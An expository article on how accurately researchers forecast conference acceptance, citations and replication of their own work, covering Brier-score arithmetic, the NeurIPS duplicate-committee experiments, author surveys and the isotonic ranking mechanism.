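# How well researchers predict the reception and influence of their own work

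## What is predicted and how predictions are scored

Researchers regularly predict how research will turn out, both their own and other people's. A doctoral student picks one project over another because it looks more likely to work. Authors judge whether a paper is strong enough for a selective conference, grant panels judge which proposals deserve money, and a laboratory that wants to build on a published finding must guess whether it would replicate. Researchers can later check many of these predictions against a clear outcome.

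How well researchers predict the reception and influence of their own work matters to anyone who chooses or funds research, because they must decide how far to trust a personal hunch, a panel's verdict or statistics about similar projects. It matters most where outcomes come slowly, as in AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A research programme in that field can run for years before anyone can tell whether it helped.

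People predict either a work's reception or its influence. Reception is how the research community first responds to the work, through acceptance, reviews and early citations. Influence is the difference the work makes to later research or practice.

### Five outcomes and when they arrive

Acceptance is the outcome known soonest. In 2021, authors submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, on 28 May and received decisions on 28 September, according to Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. The outcome is a yes or no, and there are thousands of cases a year. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers (24.52%) in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). But acceptance records what a handful of reviewers thought on one occasion, which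 is a weak guide to quality. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, fitted a simulation to the public first-round ratings at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. Their simulated 2027 conference rejected one in four of the papers that many independent reviewers would have placed in the top tenth, compared with one in eight for 2023.

Citations take longer and can keep accumulating indefinitely, so researchers have to choose a period over which to count them. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) uses three-year counts to measure short-run recognition and ten-year counts to measure long-run influence. According to *Beyond Citations* (2026), the usual convention for comparing journals is to wait at least five years. Short windows miss what *An FWCI decomposition of Science Foundation Ireland funding* (2026) calls "sleeping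 beauty" papers, which attract interest only much later.

A citation is also weak evidence that a work changed anything. In the survey behind *Status drives how we cite* (2020), authors rated 53.6% of the references in their own papers as having had at most a minor influence on their research choices. The estimated probability that a reference had a major influence rose with its citation count, but less than proportionally, from 6.2% for a work with one citation to 20.6% for a work with 10,000. Citation counts also leave out adoption in industry, use in public policy and public awareness, as Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

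Some forecasts are about a study's own result, which depends on the world rather than on readers but can still take years to arrive. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, collected forecasts from the leaders of 740 newly registered trials, starting in 2013. By June 2019 they had primary results for 104. They counted a result as positive if it showed a statistically significant difference in favour of the treatment. This measure doesn't show whether the question was worth asking or whether a second trial would have the same result.

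Replication addresses the second of those gaps by repeating a study with new data to see whether the original finding appears again, but it is not always done. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* examined 89 highly cited clinical studies and found an eligible replication for only 24. In 2026, *How Research Funders Can Support Replication*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reported that the Dutch Research Council had become the first national funder to offer grants for replication only ten years earlier. Replications can also take years to appear. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers 274 claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018. Of these, 151 (55.1%) replicated, meaning that the new data gave a statistically significant result in the original pattern.

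The replication rate depends on how success is defined. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* used thirteen methods of judging success, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, so the definition could determine whether a forecaster who said 55% throughout looked well informed. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found that one original study and one replication often provide too little information for a definite verdict. Replication also does not track importance. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that citations do not predict replicability. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, estimated that a published failure to replicate is associated with an average fall in citations of only 14%, so a finding can be wrong and remain influential.

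Lasting influence has no agreed measure and no set date on which it becomes known. Even rough proxies are slow. Patent offices publish applications eighteen months after filing and take another three to five years to examine them, and policy documents also lag. Because of these delays, *Beyond Citations*, which used data from April 2026, covered papers only up to 2019. More fundamentally, measuring the difference a work makes requires knowing what the field would have done without it, which nobody observes. Researchers who study prediction therefore tend to use outcomes they can count, and the easiest to count, such as acceptance, are the least direct measures of influence.

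### Getting the level right and getting the order right

Forecasts of yes-or-no outcomes can be judged on two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. For example, events given a probability of 0.8 should happen about 80% of the time (Prati and Johari 2026, *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*). Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

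The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher probability, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so adding twenty points to every forecast doesn't change it.

The Brier score takes in both skills at once. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

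$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, 0 is perfect, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The score also rewards honesty. Suppose an event has a true chance $q$ and the forecaster states $p$. The expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $p = q$, so a forecaster gains nothing by shading the number up or down.

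The same algebra splits the score of a whole set of forecasts into parts. Put all the cases that received the same stated probability into one group. For group $g$, let $p_g$ be that probability, $s_g$ the group's share of all cases and $r_g$ its actual rate of success. Let $b$ be the rate of success overall. Then, following the derivation in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026),

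$$\text{Brier score} = \sum_g s_g(p_g - r_g)^2 \;-\; \sum_g s_g(r_g - b)^2 \;+\; b(1-b).$$

The first term is the penalty for miscalibration. The second is the credit for discrimination, which grows as the real success rates of the judge's groups differ more. The third depends only on the base rate, which is how often the event happens in a comparable group of cases. It equals the score of a forecaster who always states the base rate, so it is the natural baseline to beat, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) recommends.

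A raw Brier score means little without a baseline, which depends on how common the predicted event is. According to figures in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, only 1.3% of psychology articles gather more than fifty citations within three years. A forecaster who gives every article a 1.3% chance of doing so would score about 0.013, close to a perfect 0, without distinguishing one article from another.

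### One hundred papers

Take 100 submissions of which a conference accepts 25. An author who says 25% for each scores $0.25 \times 0.75^2 + 0.75 \times 0.25^2 = 0.1875$. An author who says 70% for each scores $0.25 \times 0.3^2 + 0.75 \times 0.7^2 = 0.39$. (The 70% is realistic. It was the median answer when Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, surveyed authors at NeurIPS 2021, which accepted about a quarter of its submissions.)

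Suppose an author predicts a 90% chance of acceptance for the 25 papers that get in and 70% for the other 75. Every accepted paper has a higher prediction than every rejected one, so the AUC is 1. The Brier score is $0.25 \times 0.1^2 + 0.75 \times 0.7^2 = 0.37$, which is barely better than predicting 70% for every paper and about twice as bad as predicting the 25% acceptance rate for every paper.

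A fourth, more ordinary author gives the stronger half of the papers a 40% chance of acceptance and the weaker half a 10% chance. The conference accepts 20 of the 50 stronger papers and 5 of the 50 weaker ones.

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration penalty | Discrimination credit | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% for every paper | 0.1875 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 70% for every paper | 0.39 | 0.2025 | 0 | 0.5 |
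| 90% for the accepted, 70% for the rest | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.1875 | 1 |
| 40% for the stronger half, 10% for the weaker | 0.165 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.70 |

A judge who ranks outcomes correctly can therefore still get a much worse Brier score if their probabilities are too high or too low overall. Moderate skill at ranking improves the score only slightly. The fourth author has an AUC of 0.70, but their Brier score is only 0.0225 better than the score from always predicting the base rate.

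Which failing matters depends on the decision. Someone choosing one of five possible projects needs only their ranking, which the third author gets exactly right despite the awful score. Deciding whether any of the five is worth a year of work requires accurate probabilities. The third author's error is also easy to correct, because anyone who knew this author's habits could read "90%" as yes and "70%" as no, and would then score 0. For the author who says 70% for everything, the only correction available is to lower every forecast to the base rate.

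The skill of ranking projects is harder to separate from the skill of setting forecasts at the right level when several people's forecasts are pooled. If one applicant gives two projects 90% and 70%, and a more cautious colleague gives two others 60% and 40%, a funder who sorts all four by these numbers will put the first applicant's weaker project above the colleague's stronger one. Even if each person ordered their own projects correctly, differences in how high they set their forecasts can put the combined list in the wrong order.

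Judging predictions by calibration alone can mislead as badly as judging them by order alone. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) re-examined a method for adjusting the stated probabilities of programs that label images. On one standard set of images, the method cut the miscalibration penalty to about a seventh, which had made it look like the best method available. But it also more than doubled the Brier score and lowered the share of correct labels from 95.1% to 89.0%, because it removed much of the programs' ability to distinguish between classes.

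### Bias, ignorance and chance

A judge can score poorly without being at fault. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) use a simple game in *Bias, Information, Noise* to separate the possible causes of a poor score. A researcher flips a fair coin twice, and forecasters state the probability of two heads. The base rate is 25%, the same as for the hundred papers, so the Brier scores are easy to compare.

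Suppose forecasters give the probability that a coin will land heads twice in a row, and are scored by squared error, so lower is better. A forecaster who sees neither toss says 25% and scores 0.1875 on average. One who sees the first toss says 0 after tails and 50% after heads, and scores 0.125. The difference is due to the information the first forecaster lacked. A third sees neither toss, wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and so says 36% and scores about 0.20. The excess over 0.1875 comes from bias, an error that always runs in the same direction. The last forecaster watches an unrelated coin without realising it, says 0 or 50% accordingly, and scores 0.25. Satopää and colleagues call this kind of error noise. These forecasts are right on average but score worse than those of the forecaster who saw nothing. One forecast is not enough to distinguish bias from noise,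 so the relevant studies collect many.

The forecaster who saw the first toss still has an error of 0.125. If nobody has thrown the second coin yet, that error comes from chance, and no skill could remove it. If the coin has already landed and the forecaster did not look, the error comes from ignorance. The score is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires repeating the process to see whether the outcome changes.

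For conference acceptance, someone did. The organisers of NeurIPS 2021 sent a random 10% of submissions to two independent committees, neither of which knew about the other. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. That number puts a floor under everybody's Brier score. Suppose an author somehow knew a paper's exact chance $c$ of acceptance across all the committees it might draw. Two independent committees disagree about the paper with probability $2c(1-c)$, and the author's expected Brier score is $c(1-c)$, which is half of that. Half of 23% is 0.115, and without foreseeing the committee nobody could expect to do better. Each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers, so always stating the base rate would have scored 0.175. Complete knowledge of the papers was worth 0.06. (Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing reviews,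 and these count as agreements. Without them the floor is about 0.13 and the base-rate score 0.19.)

Other conferences look similar. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates from public scores that two committees at ICLR would have disagreed on 20 to 25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend. Arbuzov and colleagues find that first-round scores have become less informative, but they too see no trend up to 2025 in the final ratings, given after discussion between authors and reviewers. Their simulation of ICLR 2027 uses only early scores, and in it a second set of reviewers would accept only 47% of the papers the first set accepted. The arithmetic above then gives a floor of about 0.17, compared with 0.22 for the base rate.

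Chance on this scale can explain some bad forecasts but not all of them. An author who gave each of the 882 NeurIPS papers a 70% chance of acceptance would have scored about 0.40. Of that, 0.115 comes from chance in which committee reviewed a paper, 0.06 from ignorance about the papers, and the remaining 0.22 or so from bias.

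## Authors' predictions of whether their papers will be accepted

The fullest evidence on authors' predictions about their own papers comes from NeurIPS 2021, which received 9,034 submissions from 23,882 authors. Four days after the deadline, Rastogi and colleagues asked every author to estimate the probability, from 0% to 100%, that each of their papers would be accepted. They told authors that NeurIPS had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years, and asked them to predict the decision regardless of their own opinion of the paper's quality. Reviewers and co-authors could not see the answers. The survey received 9,907 responses, covering 6,278 papers and 26.7% of all author-paper pairs.

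### A 70% forecast for a one-in-four chance

The median predicted chance of acceptance was 70% and the mean was 67.7%. NeurIPS accepted 25.8% of the papers. More than 5% of the predictions were 100%, and fewer than 15% were below 40%.

Low predictions were much better than high ones. Up to about 35%, predictions tracked outcomes well, so a paper whose author said 20% had roughly that chance. Above 35% they had no correlation with outcomes, and papers given 90% did no better than papers given 50%. Since most answers were above 35%, most of them were nearly useless for telling strong submissions from weak ones. (Some of the accuracy at the low end may come from the 21% in the question, because an author who simply repeated it would have been about right.)

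Rastogi and colleagues scored the predictions with the Brier score, on which lower is better, and adjusted for differences between groups in where authors worked and how senior they were. Female authors scored 0.44 and male authors 0.40, a small but statistically significant difference. In a similar comparison by seniority, authors whom NeurIPS had invited to be meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviewers and recommend decisions, scored 0.33. Those invited as ordinary reviewers scored 0.36, which was not significantly different. Authors with neither invitation did worse than both groups. All of these scores are worse than the 0.25 an author would get by answering 50% every time.

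The gaps between groups may have little to do with forecasting skill. Suppose two groups of authors both give every paper a 70% chance of acceptance, and the conference accepts 25% of one group's papers and 35% of the other's. The first group scores 0.39 and the second 0.35, although they made identical forecasts. Senior authors could score better simply because more of their papers are accepted, and a difference of 0.04 between women and men could arise in the same way.

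The differences between authors' answers also seem to have made the predictions less accurate overall. Of the survey responses, 27% concerned papers that NeurIPS went on to accept. If every respondent had given the mean answer of 67.7%, their Brier score would have been about 0.36, which is better than the score for either men or women.

### Choosing the better of two papers

Authors with more than one submission also ranked their papers by scientific contribution. Rastogi and colleagues compared these rankings with the same authors' predictions of acceptance for 6,024 pairs of papers. When an author ranked one paper above the other and also gave the two different chances of acceptance, the higher-ranked paper got the better chance 92.6% of the time. In the other 7.4% of cases, authors expected the conference to prefer the paper they had ranked lower, which suggests that some distinguished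 between their own opinion and the likely opinion of reviewers.

When NeurIPS accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the accepted paper higher 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ordering the papers by the author's predicted probability of acceptance gave almost the same result.

This seems to conflict with the finding that predictions above 35% were unrelated to outcomes. The results probably differ because the overall comparison pools authors who set their forecasts at different levels, while comparing two papers by the same author avoids that problem.

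Co-authors disagreed with each other about as often as they disagreed with the conference, even though they knew the work equally or almost equally well. Rastogi and colleagues found 1,357 cases in which two co-authors had both ranked the same pair of joint papers. When both gave a clear order, they ranked the papers in opposite orders 32% of the time.

Co-authors would disagree 32% of the time if one paper in each pair really were better and each co-author independently identified it 80% of the time, because the probability that exactly one of them is wrong would be $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$. On this reading, each author is a fairly good judge. But co-authors may also value different things, in which case there is no single correct order. Rastogi and colleagues lean towards this second reading and point out that it undermines proposals to correct reviewers' scores using one author's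 ranking as the gold standard.

### Two committees for the same paper

Authors' predictions are wrong partly because acceptance depends on which committee happens to review a paper. A 2021 experiment measured this effect of chance, repeating a 2014 experiment on a larger scale.

In 2014 the programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions and randomly split the reviewers into two committees, which both judged every chosen paper. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43. The 2021 chairs, Beygelzimer and colleagues, made a separate random split for each duplicated paper and notified its authors just before the first reviews came out.

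| | 2014 | 2021, all papers | 2021, without withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 | 764 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 | 99 |
| Accepted by one committee | 43 | 203 | 203 |
| Average acceptance rate | 26.2% | 22.7% | 26.2% |
| Acceptances the other committee reversed | 49.4% | 50.6% | 50.6% |
| Best attainable Brier score | 0.130 | 0.115 | 0.133 |
| Score for always stating the acceptance rate | 0.193 | 0.176 | 0.194 |

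In both years, a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first one accepted. That proportion is less certain than the disagreement rate because it depends only on the accepted papers. For 2014, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that a second committee would have confirmed between 38% and 64% of the acceptances.

Much of the disagreement concerned borderline papers. In 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues asked committee members to look again at papers on which the committees had split. In 48% of responses, they judged the paper borderline. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% they sided with the other committee. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite verdicts.

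Individual taste explains much of this. Cortes and Lawrence separated the 2014 review scores into a part shared by all of a paper's reviewers, a part reflecting each reviewer's general harshness, and a part specific to one reviewer's opinion of one paper. After they removed the harshness, the shared and personal parts were almost exactly equal in size. An author's opinion of a paper presumably has a personal part too, which would help explain why co-authors disagree so often.

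### The best attainable score

An ideal forecaster, who knows a paper's exact chance $c$ of acceptance but not which committee it will get, has an expected Brier score of $c(1-c)$. Averaged over all papers, this is

$$\text{best score} = \text{mean}(c) - \text{mean}(c^2).$$

The mean of $c$ is the conference's acceptance rate, $a$. The mean of $c^2$ is the share of papers that two independent committees would both accept. That share equals $a$ multiplied by $s$, the fraction of one committee's acceptances that the other confirms. So

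$$\text{best score} = a - as = a(1-s).$$

If a conference accepts a quarter of its papers and a second committee would also accept half of those, the best attainable score is $0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.125$. If committees always agreed, $s$ would be 1 and the best score would be 0. If they chose papers at random, $s$ would equal $a$, and a forecaster who knew the papers could do no better than one who knew only the acceptance rate.

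Based on the published figures, the best score is 0.130 for 2014. For 2021, it is 0.115 with the withdrawn papers included or 0.133 without them. Huang excludes the withdrawn papers and estimates with 95% confidence that the 2021 disagreement rate is between 23.6% and 29.8%, which corresponds to a best score between about 0.12 and 0.15.

The calculation assumes that the two committees judged independently and under the same conditions. In the 2021 experiment the conditions were not quite the same, because some authors put more effort into answering whichever set of reviews looked more promising. For 50 papers, they replied only to the committee with the higher average score. Beygelzimer and colleagues suspect that this is why duplicated papers had a lower acceptance rate than the other papers still under review (22.7% versus 25.8%).

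The best score also measures how predictable decisions are, not how good they are. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that accept papers by their number of references. The committees would always agree, and an author who knew the rule could predict every decision, but the decisions would be worthless.

The authors did badly against these benchmarks. The groups that Rastogi and colleagues compared scored between 0.33 and 0.44. They would have had a better score, about 0.19, if they had given the acceptance rate as their prediction for every paper.

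The limit looks similar for yes-or-no forecasts. *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) estimates that an ideal forecaster of NeurIPS decisions would be right about 83% of the time. Predicting rejection for every paper would be right 74% of the time. Unlike the best Brier score, the 83% depends on an assumption about how the odds of acceptance vary from paper to paper. It also combines the acceptance rate for the whole conference with a disagreement rate that includes withdrawn papers. Applying the same method to the 764 papers that reached a decision gives about 81%.

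Konan and colleagues also trained a program to predict decisions from images of a paper's pages, with the authors' names removed. It was right 68% of the time on a test set of recent ICLR papers, half of them accepted and half rejected. After an adjustment on separate papers, its confidence matched its accuracy, so well-calibrated predictions are possible from the paper alone. The comparison with authors is not quite fair, because the program could use versions revised in response to reviews. Its accuracy was also close to chance on papers with middling review scores, where two committees would be most likely to disagree.

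The experiments also provide a benchmark for ordering papers. When both 2021 committees accepted exactly one paper from a pair, they chose the same one 82% of the time, and the 2014 figure is 83%. Authors comparing two of their own papers agreed with the conference in 66% of comparable pairs. Two papers by the same author are probably closer in quality than two picked at random, so committees would agree less often about them, and the real gap between authors and a second committee is likely smaller than 16 points.

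### Why the predictions are too high

Noise in the review process cannot explain authors' optimism. If decisions were random, every paper would have about a 25% chance of acceptance, and the noisier the process, the closer a good forecast should be to 25%.

People in the field already knew the process was noisy. Before the 2014 results came out, Cortes predicted that the committees would disagree on 25% of papers, Lawrence predicted 20%, and the median forecast on SciCast, a public forecasting site, was around 30%. The actual figure was 25.9%. These forecasters were not the 2021 respondents, but their predictions show that people not involved in a particular paper could judge the reliability of the process quite well.

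Non-response is also a weak explanation. Nearly three-quarters of the possible answers are missing, and authors who didn't respond may have been more modest. But their predictions would have had to average about 11% for the average across all authors to match the acceptance rate. Non-response can't explain the errors of those who did answer, either. NeurIPS accepted 27% of the papers they made predictions for, almost the same as the overall rate, so their papers were not unusually strong as a group.

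Wishful answers are harder to rule out. Nothing depended on the predictions, and an author who typed 100 may have been expressing hope or commitment. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that authors who feared a leak to reviewers or co-authors also had a reason to exaggerate. The researchers promised confidentiality to reduce this motive, but they did not pay for accurate predictions.

Experiments with money at stake provide only indirect evidence. In *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (2025), people who took a test voted on how the experimenters would pay them. Most voted in line with how they thought they had performed, but a notable number did not. Stated confidence is therefore somewhat related to what people will bet on but does not reliably predict it. Participants' predictions of their own scores correlated only weakly with their actual scores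 (0.24), and a third of them underestimated themselves, so a general tendency to boast does not describe them well.

The NeurIPS answers are evidence against one simple version of wishful answering, in which everyone adds a similar amount to their real belief. Predictions of 20% or 30% would then have been too high as well, but they were about right. The data are still consistent with a mixture of candid and wishful respondents. Repeating the survey with payments based on the Brier score would test this.

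Overconfidence remains the most likely main cause. The 92.6% agreement between rankings and predictions suggests that authors form an opinion of a paper and then predict as if the committee will share it. They submit papers they think are good, so most of their predictions are high. But other authors do the same, and the 21% acceptance rate given in the question already reflects that. Experience of reviewing may help people see this, which would fit the better scores of reviewers and meta-reviewers, although their higher acceptance rates could explain those scores equally well.

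### After the reviews arrive

In August 2021, after authors had seen their initial reviews, Rastogi and colleagues asked whether their opinion of each paper's contribution had changed. They received 4,435 responses, a 12.3% response rate, and 39.8% of these concerned papers that NeurIPS later accepted. Authors reported a change in about half of the responses. Even for papers that NeurIPS later rejected, authors said in more than 30% of responses that the reviews had made their opinion more positive. The question was about the paper as originally submitted, so revisions don't explain these changes, and authors answered before the final decisions. Rastogi and colleagues didn't ask for a new probability of acceptance, so the survey can't show whether the reviews made authors' predictions more realistic.

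Withdrawals suggest that authors become more realistic after seeing their reviews. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, authors withdrew 25.2% of the papers that ICLR reviewed in 2025. They withdrew 56% of papers in the lowest-scoring tenth and 0.5% of those in the highest-scoring tenth. Authors at NeurIPS 2021 also took their chances of acceptance into account. After the initial reviews, they withdrew ordinary papers at a 45% higher rate than duplicated ones, which had two chances of acceptance.

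Authors can predict acceptance far better after seeing their initial review scores than most do at submission. Arbuzov and colleagues ranked the ICLR 2025 papers by average initial score and selected as many from the top as the conference eventually accepted. The conference accepted 75% of those selected. Some authors may become too pessimistic after seeing their scores, however. Assuming that authors decided whether to withdraw based only on average scores, Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that about 9% of the papers withdrawn in 2025 would have ranked in the top quarter after many independent reviews.

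### Other surveys

There is little evidence from other fields. Rastogi and colleagues describe a survey at an Australasian engineering education conference in 2010 and 2011, in which 60 authors rated their own papers. Three-quarters gave a higher rating than the average of their reviewers, and senior academics predicted their reviews no better than junior ones. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024) cites this survey and the NeurIPS one as evidence that authors overestimate their chances of acceptance. But the engineering authors rated their papers and did not predict decisions, so their survey supports a slightly different claim. It was also very small, covering only 70 papers.

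Machine learning conferences still survey authors, but with more emphasis on rankings than on probabilities. In *Self-rankings as a predictor of scientific impact beyond peer review*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2026) used rankings for ICML 2023 because authors can inflate the score of every paper but cannot rank every paper first. They mention related experiments at ICML in 2024 and 2025 and at NeurIPS in 2025. No conference seems to have published a repeat of the 2021 probability question, so the 70% figure comes from a single conference, held before the rapid growth in submissions of the past few years.

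## Authors' rankings of their own papers

Authors who rank their papers cannot overrate all of them, as they can when giving probabilities, because moving one paper up moves another down. But a ranking can't compare one author's papers with another's, and an author with a single paper has nothing to rank. At ICML 2023, only 24.3% of authors submitted more than one paper, according to *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, although 77.0% of the papers had at least one such author.

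### The isotonic mechanism

Weijie Su of the University of Pennsylvania proposed a way for conferences to use these rankings, called the isotonic (order-preserving) mechanism, in *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (2021). Each author ranks their papers from best to worst before seeing any reviews. The conference then replaces the review scores with the closest scores that follow the author's order. Su developed the theory in *A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism* (2022).

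Number an author's papers in the order the author gave, best first, and let $y_i$ be the average review score of paper $i$. The adjusted scores $r_i$ are the solution to

$$\min_{r_1,\dots,r_n}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-r_i)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad r_1\ge r_2\ge\dots\ge r_n.$$

Suppose an author ranks three papers A, B, C from best to worst, and the reviewers give them 5, 7 and 4. These scores contradict the ranking because A scores lower than B. The smallest adjustment that fixes this is to give A and B the same score $m$, chosen to minimise $(5-m)^2+(7-m)^2$, which gives $m=6$. C's score already fits the ranking, so the adjusted scores are 6, 6 and 4.

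Other rankings of the same papers would have given other results:

| Author's ranking | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C (same order as the reviewers) | 5 | 7 | 4 | 16 |
| A, B, C | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| B, C, A | 4.5 | 7 | 4.5 | 16 |
| C, A, B | 5.33 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 16 |

A ranking never changes the total score of an author's papers, so it can't raise their scores as a group. It only moves scores closer together where it contradicts the reviewers.

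If the author's ranking is correct, the adjusted scores are at least as close to the papers' true quality as the raw scores were. This is because the lists of scores that fit a given ranking form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two such lists also fits. The adjustment moves the raw scores to the nearest point in this set, which never increases their distance to any point in the set, including the true scores. Su shows that the improvement is largest when reviews are noisy and the author has many papers, as is typical of large machine learning conferences.

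### When an honest ranking pays

All of this depends on authors ranking their papers honestly. Su proved that honesty maximises an author's expected payoff under three assumptions. Authors must know the true order of their papers. Reviewers' errors must follow the same distribution for each of an author's papers, though reviewers may be harsh or lenient overall. The author's payoff must be the sum of a convex function of each paper's score, meaning that each extra point is worth at least as much as the one before it.

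An example with two papers shows why the last assumption matters. If their true qualities are 7 and 5 and reviewers score them perfectly, an honest ranking leaves the scores unchanged, while a reversed ranking changes both to 6. The author does no better by lying if going from 6 to 7 is worth at least as much as going from 5 to 6. Su defends the assumption by pointing out that a conference talk brings slightly more attention than a poster, while a best-paper award brings far more than either.

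Su also proved that, under these assumptions, a ranking is the most detailed information a conference can rely on authors to report honestly. Any question that authors always answer honestly must amount to comparing their own papers. "Is this paper worth at least a 7?" fails because the author gains by saying yes. No informative question works for an author with only one paper. *Isotonic Mechanism for Exponential Family Estimation in Machine Learning Peer Review* (2023) shows that coarser comparisons can work, such as asking authors only for their best paper. If the conference lets authors choose how many groups to sort their papers into, the proof doesn't rule out that they will call all their papers equally good.

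Many authors, however, simply want as many acceptances as possible, and their payoff isn't convex. If the conference in the two-paper example accepts everything scoring 6 or more, an honest ranking gets one paper in and a reversed ranking gets both in. Zhang, Schoenebeck and Su (2023), in *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review*, describe a more blatant version, in which an author with one outstanding paper and several borderline ones ranks the outstanding paper last. With scores of 9, 5, 5 and 5, all four papers come out at 6. (The Su here is again Weijie Su, criticising his own mechanism.)

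Their alternative is to review an author's papers one at a time, in the author's order. In the simplest version, the conference stops at the first rejection and turns down the remaining papers unread. Putting a weak paper first then risks ending the process before anyone reads the strong one, so ranking honestly is best even for an author who cares only about the number of acceptances. In simulations based on ICLR data, Zhang and colleagues found that a conference could cut its reviewing by about 20% without lowering the quality of the papers it accepts. But if reviewing is as noisy as it was at NeurIPS, the simplest version would often reject several papers because of one unlucky decision. Gentler versions let good scores on earlier papers offset a bad one.

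### Rankings and review scores at ICML 2023

Su and several co-authors used ICML 2023, which received 6,538 submissions from 18,535 authors, to test how informative authors' rankings of their own papers are. Right after the deadline, on 26 January 2023, they emailed the authors and asked those with several submissions to rank their papers by quality, with ties allowed. They received rankings from 1,342 authors, about 30% of those eligible. The rankings covered 2,592 papers, and the longest included 17.

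The researchers told authors that their rankings would not affect any decision. This removed the motive to cheat, but it means the experiment cannot show how authors would rank their papers if the rankings counted. Of those asked, 59.4% said they would be likely to give the same ranking if the conference used it for decisions.

Reviewers agreed only weakly with authors' rankings. Before authors replied to the reviews, their top-ranked papers averaged 4.80 on a ten-point scale and their lowest-ranked papers averaged 4.50. ICML accepted 37.8% of the top-ranked papers and 26.1% of the lowest-ranked. For 42.2% of authors, the paper they had ranked last scored at least as high as the one they had ranked first.

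Authors as a group had a fair idea of how often reviewers would disagree with their rankings, even if they could not predict what a committee would decide on a particular paper. The survey asked them for the probability that their lowest-ranked paper would score at least as high as their top-ranked one, and the average answer was 36.6%. That was too optimistic by about six points, whereas the acceptance forecasts at NeurIPS were too optimistic by more than forty.

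In *Rejoinder*, a reply to published comments on the experiment, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the isotonic mechanism. They took one review of each paper at random, adjusted its score using the author's ranking, and compared the result with the average score from the paper's other reviews. The adjustment reduced the average squared error from 2.55 to 2.17 for authors with two papers, and from 2.16 to 1.00 for the two authors who ranked 17 papers.

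The fall in error overstates how much authors know. Averaging two papers' scores cancels some of the noise in reviewers' scores even if the ranking is wrong, and this reduces the error whenever the papers are close in quality. Even a random ranking would therefore do so for many authors. The gap between 4.80 and 4.50 is more direct evidence that the rankings contain information.

### Rankings and later citations

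Weak agreement between authors and reviewers might mean that authors judge their papers poorly, or that reviewers do. Citations provide another measure to compare with authors' rankings. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) counts the citations that the ranked papers received in the 16 months from 23 July 2023, when the conference opened. The researchers could match 1,527 papers, by 797 authors, to citation records. Half of these papers had at least 4 citations, the mean was 14.7, and the most cited had 979.

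Authors' top-ranked papers received 19.99 citations on average, about twice as many as their lowest-ranked papers. The ratio was about the same among accepted papers (27.4 against 13.8) and among rejected ones (12.4 against 6.4). The ratio was similar for stars on GitHub, where programmers share code and mark projects they like. Accepted papers with matching code averaged 755 stars if their authors ranked them first and 347 if last.

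The typical difference is much smaller than these averages suggest. Among accepted papers, the median top-ranked paper had 8 citations and the median lowest-ranked paper had 6. Among rejected papers, the medians were 3 and 2. Most of the gap between the averages comes from a small number of highly cited papers. Of the top-ranked papers, 16.8% gained more than 35 citations, compared with 6.8% of the lowest-ranked ones.

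Of the 22 papers that gained more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by at least one author and 5 had been ranked last by at least one. (One paper is in both groups because its authors disagreed, and one is in neither.) Ties aside, the 797 authors can have ranked at most 797 papers first, which is 52% of the total, so a random set of 22 papers would include, on average, at most 11 or 12 that an author had ranked first. Authors did clearly better than that, but the evidence rests on a difference of five or six papers.

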